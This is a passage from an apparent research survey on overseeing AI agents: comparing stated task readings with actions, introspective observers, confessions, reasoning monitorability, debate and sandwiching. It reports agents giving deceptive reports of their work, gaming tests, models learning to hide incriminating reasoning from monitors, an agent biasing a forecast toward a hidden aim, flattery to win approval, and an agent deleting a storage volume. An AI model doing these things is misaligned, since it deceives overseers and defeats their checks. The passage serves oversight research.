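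Signal's encryption software required much more reading. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved properties of the messaging protocol's reference code, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean checked it against the approved specification. The proofs are about 250 times as long as the material they rest on, so reading only that material saves a great deal of work. But it still runs to 26,000 lines, the length of several novels, and people would have to read it far more closely than a novel.

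OpenAI's recent mathematics falls between these cases. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that after the August release, the task left for people was to read the formal statements and decide whether they were the questions that mattered. The release's review status was "agent-reviewed", which suggests that an AI system had done at least some of that reading.

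In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Roughly, it says that waves can focus very intensely only for a short time. Precisely, it is an inequality that limits a wave's size, averaged over space and time, by the wave's size and smoothness at the start. The strength of the inequality depends on its exponents, so a formal statement that demanded slightly more smoothness at the start could be true and provable without being Sogge's conjecture. A specialist therefore has to check the exponents and the definitions of size and smoothness against the 1991 conjecture, but can do this without following the proof.

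The models found the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" and says that it asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. The mathematicians advised OpenAI to publish both versions immediately.

OpenAI handled another result from the same release differently. Its models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that three experts are leading the effort to check and explain the proof. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, formulated the hypothesis with Francis Zane, so they can judge firsthand whether the Lean statement is the one they meant.

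## Whether a stated reading predicts what the model does

The most common agent error in the study by Zhou and colleagues was a mismatch between the action listed and the action taken. In a travel task, one agent listed a click on 4 July as the start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. A user who read only the list would have approved the dates. The study had eight participants and three agents, too few to show how common such mismatches are.

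Checking a stated reading prevents a failure only if the agent acts on that reading. In the earlier model of checking, a mismatch between the stated reading and what the agent does lowers *d*, the share of misreadings that the check catches. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the misreadings that appear in the stated reading, but a quarter of all misreadings do not appear there. Then *d* is 60%. If the agent misreads 20% of tasks and fails at 30% of those it reads correctly, the check prevents 8.4 failures per 100 tasks, compared with 11.2 if every misreading appeared in the stated reading.

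### Four gaps between the words and the action

The sales manager could approve a sensible description of the report and still receive calendar quarters, for any of four reasons.

- **Vague wording.** The agent says it will "report Q1 sales", which is true of both periods.
- **A changed plan.** The agent intends to use July to September, but a file fails to load and it switches to a ready-made summary table that uses calendar quarters.
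- **A mistaken report.** The agent says it will use fiscal quarters, then calls a database function that counts from January.
- **A deceptive report.** The agent has found that it cannot get the fiscal figures, but says it used them.

The manager sees the same table each time, but the remedies differ. Making the model more honest would not fix vague wording, because the vague statement is already true. A mistaken report and a deceptive one can be identical, so telling them apart requires evidence about what the model had worked out.

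### When the next action differs from the stated one

*PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured mismatches between what phone-operating agents said they would do and what they did. The starting model, trained in the usual way on whether its actions were right, took the action it had just described in 83.7% of the cases that a rule could judge. In one mismatch, it described a downward swipe and then swiped up. The model was describing its next action, so a plan approved several minutes earlier may be a worse guide to what it will do.

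*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) describes agents that choose the right target on the screen but click in the wrong place, which it calls a grounding error. A grounding error could explain the wrong date in July, in which case the agent read the task correctly but made a mistake in carrying it out.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, found that phone agents more often followed correct reasoning with a wrong action than wrong reasoning with a correct action, and that this persisted in the largest models they tested. The second kind of mismatch also matters, because a reviewer's correction may do harm if the agent describes the wrong step but would have taken the right one.

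Training that improves an agent's success at tasks can make its stated steps either a better or a worse guide to its actions. Cai and colleagues looked for attempts in which the stated step was right but the action was wrong, then corrected the action without penalising the stated step. Agreement between stated steps and actions rose to 89.7%, and success on a set of Android tasks rose from 60.3% to 69.0%. When they corrected wrong actions without first checking the stated step, success rose only slightly, to 61.2%, and agreement fell to 80.0%.

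### When the agent leaves its plan

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write a plan and then choose actions one at a time with the plan in view. They counted a run as following the plan if every step that a program could check appeared in the planned order, even with other actions in between. On three of four benchmarks, only 12–45% of runs followed the plan. The range in the abstract, 22–45%, omits one model's result on software tasks. Models followed longer plans less often. On one set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 followed 73% of its shortest plans but only 6% of those with more than ten steps.

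These figures are rough. The program's agreement with two human raters was 0.31 and 0.34 (1 is perfect), and the raters' agreement with each other was only 0.35. A plan is too loose to hold an agent to if people cannot agree on whether the agent followed it. A model's ratings of plan quality also poorly predicted whether the agent succeeded, with a correlation of at most 0.18 on simulated household tasks.

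*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a plan in their instructions, so the plan was more like one that a person has approved. The steps were to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Across 21,120 runs with this plan and variations on it, the agents varied in how closely they followed their instructions. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy. Devstral-small reproduced the bug before fixing it even when the plan put reproduction after the fix.

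The researchers suggest that models fall back on habits from training, and that the plan influences them less as error messages and file contents accumulate. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success rates for all four models, though it clearly improved adherence to the plan for only one. Some departures from the plan are sensible, since an agent that can see the cause of a bug may not need to reproduce it. A person who approved the plan would still want to know about a departure that changed what the agent delivered.

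### What models say about their own behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and compared the predictions with measured behaviour in nine evaluations. The average correlation was only 0.04 when the models saw just a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so the predictions seem to reflect general knowledge of AI assistants.

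The models also predicted less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were no better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour. An agent's assurance that it will stay within its instructions is therefore weak evidence that it will do so.

This test concerns a model's tendencies across many situations, whereas a restatement concerns only its current task. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this difference matters. A model may already be computing features of its next reply when someone asks about them, but no single computation contains its rate of giving in to users.

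### A separate channel for questions about the model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests predictions about single replies. It adds a separate role to the model, the *observer*, which answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and has access to the same internal computation. The assistant does not see the observer's questions or answers. Questions asked between the user's message and the reply are about what the assistant will do, and questions asked after the reply are about what it did.

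The researchers trained the observer on Qwen3.6-27B in two stages. In the first, they collected five replies to each of many prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote questions and answers that fitted at least four of the five. The observer learned to give those answers from the prompt alone. It also learned to describe replies the assistant had already given under a hidden instruction, such as one to adopt a certain persona. There were 24,950 examples of each kind.

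In the second stage, the observer practised reasoning before it answered. It either predicted how often a behaviour would occur after an edit to the prompt, or picked the assistant's likely reply from a set that also included replies from four other models. The researchers rewarded it for matching what the assistant did. In both stages, they also trained the assistant to stay close to its original behaviour.

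The test of predictions made before the reply had 489 multiple-choice questions about the reply's topic, opening words, degree of commitment, format, and the specific example or value it would name. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Who predicts | All questions | Specific example or value |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 71% | 71% |
| Observer | 63% | 60% |
| The assistant, asked directly | 58% | 62% |
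| The same model, shown the prompt as a text to judge | 50% | 39% |
| GLM-5.3, a larger outside model | 48% | 35% |
| An outside model trained on the observer's examples | 43% | 31% |

An activation oracle is a model trained to put into words another model's activations, the numbers that model computes while processing text. It did best here, perhaps partly because its training included predicting upcoming replies. With four options, as in the published example, guessing would be right 25% of the time.

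So the model contains information about its coming reply that outsiders lack, but the observer still got more than a third of the questions wrong. The observer did no better than the assistant on questions about a specific example or value, which are the closest to the question of which quarter the agent will use. The test also covers only single chat replies, not how an agent will resolve an ambiguous request or what it will do thirty actions later.

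The main results come from questions asked after the reply and are reported as AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of the behaviour than to a randomly chosen case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Five evaluations covered giving in to a user's opinion, changing an answer under pressure, gaming software tests, making false claims such as having run code, and shifting estimates for irrelevant reasons.

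| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same training given to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained on general examples of honesty | 0.864 |
| Outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Original assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |

Two larger outside models trained on the observer's examples scored only 0.684 and 0.647, so sharing the assistant's weights seems to help. The observer's advantage is less secure than the table suggests. A special prompt raised the score for honesty training to 0.884, and the observer's score fell to 0.823, level with GLM-5.3, when it reasoned before answering. The test of gaming had only 40 cases, and all the results concern one assistant that replied without written reasoning.

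One of these evaluations separated lies from mistakes. The researchers asked each science question neutrally 15 times and kept the questions that got a stable answer. They then put each of these in a harmful context and counted it as a lie if the assistant switched answers in at least four of five attempts. A deployed agent seldom does the same task 20 times, so its user will rarely have this evidence.

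Training the observer also made the assistant more forthcoming and raised the score for direct questions from 0.776 to 0.892. But it changed the assistant's behaviour, and in a sample of the prediction examples, only 70% of the answers the observer had learned still fitted the assistant's new replies. Blandfort and Pawar had the same difficulty when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, because the training changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict.

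Researchers disagree about whether such results show that a model has special access to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one exchange on the question. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. Song and colleagues replied that models predict similar models well, and that a model is most similar to itself. For someone checking an agent's reading, the prediction's accuracy matters more than its source.

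### Confessions after the work

In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published work on *confessions*, a method that trains a model to report whether it followed its instructions. The method suits broken constraints, the largest group of complaints in recorded coding sessions, because the agent had usually received the instruction it broke. For example, an agent asked for a "minimal change" could admit that it added a migration.

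*Introspective Oversight* points out that a model can honestly report only what it can tell about itself. An agent that took "Q1" to mean January to March could sincerely report that it had followed the manager's instructions. A confession also comes after the work, so it can make a problem quicker to find but cannot prevent it.

### Whether written reasoning reflects what drives an answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning may reveal an assumption that the restatement leaves out. Two studies from 2023 cast doubt on whether it reliably does. Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts and found that the cues could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning, for instance by inserting mistakes, and found that how much this changed the answer varied widely between tasks.

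Models trained specifically to reason still have this problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a 2025 experiment that put hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary for the answer. Two models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, depended more on their written reasoning. The tasks were judging sentiment and solving simple maths problems, which a strong model may be able to do without writing out its reasoning. Models probably depend more on written steps in long agent tasks.

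A model's reasoning can help a monitor even when it omits some of what caused the answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *faithfulness*, how closely the reasoning reflects what shaped the answer, from *monitorability*, how reliably a monitor can detect a given behaviour from the reasoning. In coding tasks, monitors that read the reasoning have caught more cheating than monitors that saw only actions and outputs.

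Fu and colleagues also show that a common score can overstate how much of a hint's effect a monitor catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hint raises the rate of a certain answer from 20% to 50%. Then of every 100 such answers given with the hint, at least 60 occurred because of it. If a monitor flags 60 of the 100, the usual score credits it with catching all of the hint's effect. But up to 40 of those flags may have fallen on answers the model would have given anyway, in which case the monitor caught only 20 of the 60 answers caused by the hint, or a third.

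They trained models to mention the influence of such cues, and both the higher and lower estimates generally improved. But in one test with a small model, the score based on the higher estimate rose by 12.5 points while the score based on the lower one fell by 6.2. Training a model to satisfy a monitor can also have the opposite effect, teaching it to leave out incriminating reasoning. *Introspective Oversight* cites OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra as evidence that reasoning is becoming harder to monitor as models improve.

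A more direct test of a stated reason is to change what the model cited. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes experiments that edit a prompt and measure whether the behaviour changes. If the sales agent says it chose January to March because of a column label, someone could rename the column and run the task again.

### Holding the agent to what the person approved

Software can also compare the agent's actions with what was approved, without relying on the agent's account. *Soteria* (2026) checks a plan against formal rules, then checks each tool call before it runs, because the agent may depart from even a fully verified plan. It blocks any call that would break a rule and reminds the agent of the planned next steps. It would stop a query for January only if someone had written the permitted dates into the rules.

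*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) compares the changes an agent actually makes with the outcome the person approved. Its system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to one run and decides whether to keep the changes. On twelve business tasks, it rejected the mismatches in all 39 combinations of task and fault, each repeated three times, and accepted every clean run. But the researchers had specified the approved outcomes independently before the runs, which is the hard part when a request is underspecified.

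Forcing an agent to follow its plan can help or hurt. Oota and colleagues built a program that carries out a plan without revising it. Compared with giving DeepSeek-V4 the plan as advice, the program raised success on household tasks from 48% to 56% but lowered it on a set of web tasks from 47% to 37%. Their headline gain, from 48% to 92%, came from a program that tries several plans and keeps the best result.

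An alternative is to let the agent change its method within limits. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a debugging task that permits reading code, editing a test and running it in isolation. The agent can adopt a new subgoal, but it cannot use that subgoal to change credentials or act on live systems. Such a limit could have stopped the PocketOS agent, which deleted a storage volume while trying to fix a credential problem.

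An approval can also go out of date even if the plan stays the same. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) compares the record of the approval with the current facts just before the agent acts. If an agent has approval to issue an insurance policy but the applicant's details have changed, the system has to decide whether the approval still applies.

These designs depend on what the person approved. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approval prompts that range from a single action to an abstract plan and differ in how much of the action they show. Approving an abstract plan once means fewer interruptions, but if the plan says only "report Q1 sales", the software has nothing to check a date against. If it asked again after every small change, people would go back to approving without reading.

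### Which gaps each measure can detect

| Measure | Vague wording | Changed plan | Mistaken report | Deceptive report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State dates, files and limits exactly | Yes, if the person knows the right ones | No | No | No |
| Ask the assistant what it will do | Sometimes | No, if the change comes later | Weakly | No |
| Ask an observer or activation oracle | Sometimes | Untested in long runs | Partly | Partly, mostly after the reply |
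| Read the written reasoning | Sometimes | If the reasoning mentions it | Sometimes | Unreliably |
| Ask for a confession | No | If the agent recognises the departure | No | Its main purpose, but only after the work |
| Ask again when the plan changes | No | Yes, if software detects the change | No | No |
| Compare actions or changes with the approval | No | Yes, where the approval is specific | Yes, where the approval is specific | Yes, if the agent cannot alter the records |

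For the sales report, it would work well for the manager to approve exact dates, "1 July to 30 September", and for a program to check the dates in the query against them before the query runs. This check catches a mismatch whether it came from a new plan, a mistake or a lie. But it doesn't show which of these was the cause, and someone deciding whether to give the agent more freedom would need to know.

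## Checking the reading as a method of scalable oversight

Suppose the sales manager asks the agent to forecast next year's sales so the company can decide how many people to hire. The agent builds a statistical model that the manager can't follow. The manager can't tell whether the model handles seasonal changes properly, but does know that the forecast should cover only the company's shops, since the website needs no new staff.

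People usually know their own aims better than they can judge expert work. An hour of the manager's attention may therefore prevent more failures if spent before the work starts than after it ends. With our earlier invented figures, checking the result was better than checking the reading only if it found more than about 36% of failures. The manager is unlikely to find that many in a statistical model.

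People at AI companies already supervise some work mainly by stating what they want. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the output. The paper objects that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. This objection is strong when the manager approves the forecast, but weak when the manager approves the reading "shops only", which the manager understands completely.

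The argument fails when users do not know what the task requires, as with the retry module. It also needs evidence that answering questions about their aims gets people better expert work.

### Sandwiching

To test an oversight method, researchers need tasks that are too hard for the supervisor but that someone else can score. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, in which the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts who score the outcome. Bowman and colleagues developed the idea in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but lack some of the skill or knowledge it needs. After each round, the researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the experiment.

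In Bowman and colleagues' first test, people who could question a model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that, on factual questions, participants were less likely to be right when they talked to the model for more than one turn. Participants could have done well without being able to spot the model's mistakes, by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. Recchia and colleagues also point out that the advantage of combining answers this way shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

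Knowing a person's aims is different from knowing general facts. A better model will know more statistics than the manager, but it won't know that only the shops are hiring unless someone has told it or written it down. It may get better at guessing, for instance by finding the hiring plan. Even so, the manager's knowledge of their own aims should stay useful for longer than their knowledge of general facts.

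### A tree of small decisions

In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou and colleagues apply sandwiching to a model's reading of a task. A non-expert who wants a website begins with a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", and the agent then works through the requirements with them.

1. It splits the task into a tree with five main branches: a product overview, core functions, general qualities such as speed and security, business rules, and the design of the user's experience. Each branch ends in small topics.
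2. It takes one topic at a time and asks closed questions, in which the user chooses between options or ranks them. The user can also answer "don't care" if the matter is outside their concern, or "don't know" if they do not understand it.
3. It summarises the answers on that topic and adds them to a record of the user's preferences.
4. It revises the rest of the tree to fit the record, so an early answer can change which topics come later.
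5. When it has covered every topic, it writes a requirements document from the record.

The document is a long statement of what the model took the task to be. Zhou and colleagues score it instead of the software because reviewing code takes expertise, and because coding mistakes are hard to tell apart from misunderstood requirements.

One real user wanted a tool to monitor how quickly a website loads around the world. The agent asked whether to judge "slow" by the time until the main content appears, by the time until the server first responds, or to let the system decide, and it recommended the last option. The user accepted, so the agent decided what "slow" meant. Closed questions are easy to answer, but users can just as easily hand the decision back to the agent.

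For the main test, Zhou and colleagues had language models write requirements documents for 37 real websites and treated these as what the users wanted. DeepSeek-R1 played the user and could see the relevant document. Qwen3-235B scored each new document by the share of the intended requirements it met. Language models therefore played both the non-expert and the expert in this sandwiching setup.

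| Model writing the document | Coding agent, no questions | Free-form dialogue | Requirement tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 (Codex) | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 (Claude Code) | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 (Gemini CLI) | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The 54% improvement reported in the abstract compares scores of 0.554 and 0.359 on Gemini, where the free-form dialogue did worse than asking nothing. The improvement over the coding agents was 39% for Codex, 19% for Gemini CLI and about 4% for Claude Code. The 54% also depends on how the scores for the document's five parts are combined, and it falls to 31% if the parts get equal weight.

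The coding agents couldn't ask anyone questions, so some of the tree's advantage must come from access to a user who knew the answers. But the free-form dialogue had the same access and still scored below the coding agent for two of the three models. How the agent asks seems to matter a lot. Closed questions without the tree improved the section on core functions by 4.7%, and a version with the tree improved it by 11.7%.

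The evidence from people is limited. Zhou and colleagues hired one non-expert, who used the method with GPT-5 on ten cases, and the documents improved as the person covered more topics. The study did not compare the method with another. The researchers also supplied the requirements, so the test cannot show whether people know their own aims well enough for the method to work.

Answering the questions can be difficult even when the aims are written down. Zhou and colleagues gave human annotators a user's full requirements and asked them to answer on the user's behalf. Across 272 examples, the annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 matched the answers they agreed on 68% of the time, so the simulated users in the main test often chose differently from people.

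The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from the documents. The same model scored the sites, which met 66% of the intended requirements with the requirement tree and 34% without any questions. Human judges looked at the sites that could be put online and also preferred those made with the tree.

Zhou and colleagues warn that the method may amplify an early misunderstanding. For example, if the agent wrongly concludes that the recipe site is a business, it might ask which payment methods to accept and how to rank paid recipes, and sensible answers would take the site further from what the user wanted. They also say the method is not meant for safety-critical work.

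### Helping people judge the result

Most research on scalable oversight is about making the finished work easier to judge. In *critique*, a model points out possible flaws, for example that the forecast counts returned goods as sales. The manager could check this claim even if they couldn't have found the flaw alone.

Researchers usually compare *debate*, where models argue for opposing answers before a human or AI judge, with *consultancy*, where a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from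 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, the change from 51.3% to 48.8% was not statistically significant.

Debate clearly helped, but people still chose the false statement 42% of the time, when guessing would be wrong half the time. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence or a similar measure, might work better. A weighted-voting version raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.

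Another approach has the models work together to find the source of their disagreement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that this improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. If two forecasts differ because only one includes the website, the manager could immediately say whether it should be included. The method can therefore uncover a misreading, but only if the two models read the request differently.

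These methods may help less as the gap between the judge and the model widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues modelled oversight as a contest between players of unequal ability in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), and applied the model to debate and three other games. According to the summary of their results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

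### Checking a claim by asking questions

A person can also test a claim by asking for details and checking some of them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when this is reliable. For example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks a requirement, asks how the schedule meets it, and checks the answer against fixed records. Each check that passes adds evidence. The organiser accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out.

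The organiser has to choose which requirements to check at random, so that the model cannot steer the checks away from a conflict. Suppose a bad schedule breaks a quarter of its requirements. The chance that it passes *k* random checks is then 0.75^*k*, which falls below 5% after 11 checks. If it breaks only one of its 20 requirements, the chance is 0.95^*k*, which takes 59 checks to fall below 5%. In that case, it would be better for the organiser to check all 20 requirements once.

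Extra checks also make it more likely that a correct claim will be rejected, because people make mistakes. If the organiser does each check correctly 98% of the time, a good schedule passes all 11 checks with probability 0.98¹¹, or about 80%. Zhang and colleagues prove general versions of both results, for a model that can give any answers and a person who sometimes errs. They also show that several small checks can meet a standard that one large check cannot, if each small check is easy enough to do reliably.

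Their experiments had no human participants. Language models played both roles on difficult exam questions, and answers that survived questioning were more accurate than the others for some pairs of models but not for all. Splitting up a review has also failed with people. In experiments from 2020 that Zhang and colleagues cite, each judge saw one step of an argument, and the combined verdict was unreliable. A user who settles website requirements one topic at a time could have a similar problem, since each answer may look fine even if the answers don't fit together.

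This procedure doesn't change the claim under review. Suppose the organiser used "no conflicts" to mean that no speaker has two talks in a row, but the agent took it to mean no double bookings. Every check of the agent's claim could pass even if the schedule isn't what the organiser wanted. Debaters and critics can also miss the mistake if they judge the schedule by the agent's definition.

Automatic checks have the same weakness. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how unlikely the first model's answer is according to a second model. On a broad test of knowledge, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. But a second model that also takes "Q1" to mean January to March will not assign a low probability to the manager's report.

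### When wrong answers are persuasive

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings, or a model that imitates them, supply the reward. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. After training, the models were barely more accurate, but the share of their wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the story questions with one type of reward, and from 29.6% to 47.9% on programming.

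In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the original study's code and described serious flaws. The training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. When they repaired one of the story experiments and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, but they did not repeat the tests with people. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the original figures are poor evidence of how strong that incentive is in normal training.

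Other experiments show that people have trouble rejecting wrong answers even without such training. Recchia and colleagues asked people to judge answers from GPT-4, after telling them it was usually but not always right. Reading arguments for both possible answers gave no overall advantage, though it helped when GPT-4 was wrong. In a second study, people researched the answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that people did not follow advice significantly less when the persuader argued for a wrong answer.

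*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience with an assistant helps people judge whether to trust it. People answered questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed some of them with an assistant that had been either always right or always wrong. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the assistant's record made no difference. A manager who receives a forecast has to wait a year to learn whether it was right.

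In the same experiments, assistants argued more successfully for true answers than for false ones only when the participant had been very confident at the start. This somewhat supports checking the reading, because the manager is probably very confident that the website needs no staff and much less confident about how to adjust for the seasons. However, the questions were about facts, and nobody seems to have run the same experiment on people's own aims. An agent might persuade the manager that the forecast should include the website by arguing that online orders draw customers away from the shops.

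### Three forecasts that fail

Besides honest misreadings and execution errors, there is a third possibility: an agent that states the right reading but pursues another aim.

| | Checking the stated reading | Checking the result |
|---|---|---|
| Honest misreading | Catches it if the reading is specific and the manager knows the answer | Catches it only if someone compares the result with what the manager wanted |
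| Honest execution error | Misses it, unless a plan reveals it in advance | Can catch it, with enough expertise or help |
| Right reading, different aim | Misses it | Can catch it, but the agent may choose faults that are hard to find |

Suppose the agent honestly takes "sales" to include website sales. If it writes "I will forecast total sales from the shops and the website", the manager can correct it in seconds. A statistician who reviews the finished model would notice the problem only if they knew what the forecast was for.

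If the agent understands that the manager wants only the shops included but then counts returned goods as sales, the manager will rightly approve its reading of the task. A critic, a debater or a statistician could find the mistake, and comparing the result with last year's figures could also reveal it. For this kind of failure, the manager's hour is better spent checking the finished work, preferably with help.

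In the third case, the agent has learned in training that managers rate optimistic forecasts highly. It says it will forecast shop sales as accurately as possible, which is what the manager wants. Then it makes several defensible choices that all raise the forecast. For instance, it leaves out a bad year as unusual and assumes that a new shop will grow as fast as the best old ones.

Checking the stated reading does not stop this, because the statement is right. Random questions may not help either, since each choice looks acceptable when the manager examines it alone. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees apply only to claims that are definitely true or false, and only if a false claim has a known chance of failing each check. The claim "This forecast is as accurate as possible" does not meet those conditions. Debate seems better suited, because an opponent has a reason to point out that every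 choice leans the same way. The judge would then have to decide whether that was bias or good judgement.

Success at finding honest mistakes can also be a poor guide to success at finding deliberate ones. A reviewer who finds 60% of accidental errors may find far fewer of the errors an agent chooses because reviewers tend to miss them. Methods for finding hidden aims have to work against an agent that is trying to defeat them.

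The approved reading would still help someone investigate the forecast. Without it, the agent could say it thought the manager wanted an optimistic figure for investors. If the manager had approved "the most likely figure, for hiring", that explanation would no longer work. The investigator could then focus on whether the agent made a mistake or pursued another aim, using the previous section's tests of stated readings and actions.

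None of these studies shows that a method works against all three failures in ordinary use. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

### Training on approved readings

Developers could also use people's approval of readings to train agents. People can give this approval before an expensive run, and they are judging something they know about. Zhou and colleagues tried a version of this, again with simulated users, by training a small model to ask questions that users would not answer with "don't care". The average score of the documents rose from 0.527 to 0.536, though another table in the same paper gives the starting score as 0.532, which would roughly halve the gain. Adding rewards based on the intended requirements raised the score to 0.559.

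Rewarding a model for approval helps only to the extent that the approver judges well. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who could not edit plans trusted flawed and perfect plans equally often, so a reward based on their trust would not have favored the good plans. Users may be better at judging whether a model has read their own task correctly, but a model can also learn to win approval without reading the task correctly.

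The easiest way for a model to get its reading approved is to be vague. "You want a forecast of next year's sales" is hard for a manager to reject, whatever they meant. A model could also repeat details the person has just given, recommend an option on every question, or flatter the person. Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to successful persuasion in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. A model could learn all this without intending to deceive, because such readings earned more reward.

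Something similar has happened in training with AI judges. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes models that learned to needlessly reaffirm details of the conversation and ask superfluous clarifying questions because a small judge model rewarded these habits. A stronger judge was harder to fool. The models had a different task, imitating human speakers, but the same habits would make an agent look careful about its reading.

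Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, compared two rewards for clarification questions in simulated customer service. One came from a judge that rated the quality of the question. The other measured how much the answer told the model about the user's goal:

*R* = [log *P*(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log *P*(*G* | *x*)] / *L*.

Here *G* is the user's true goal, *x* is the conversation so far, *Q* and *A* are the question and its answer, and *L* is the length of the written goal. The reward is positive if the exchange raises the probability the model assigns to the true goal, and zero if there is no question.

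Suppose the model gives the shops-only forecast a probability of 40%, and a specific question raises this to 98%. Without the division by *L*, the reward is log(0.98/0.40), or about 0.9. If the model asks the manager to confirm "a forecast of next year's sales", the probability stays at 40% and the reward is zero, even though the manager says yes.

Without clarification, an agent succeeded at 15.4% of tasks on average. It succeeded at 13.2% with questions from a model trained on the judge's ratings, and at 17.8% with questions from a model trained on information. Training on the judge's ratings helped slightly on retail tasks but hurt performance on airline tasks. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the difference comes from a few tasks. Deng and colleagues also needed a strict simulated user, because if the user revealed the goal in reply to any question, the model could earn the reward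 by asking vague questions.

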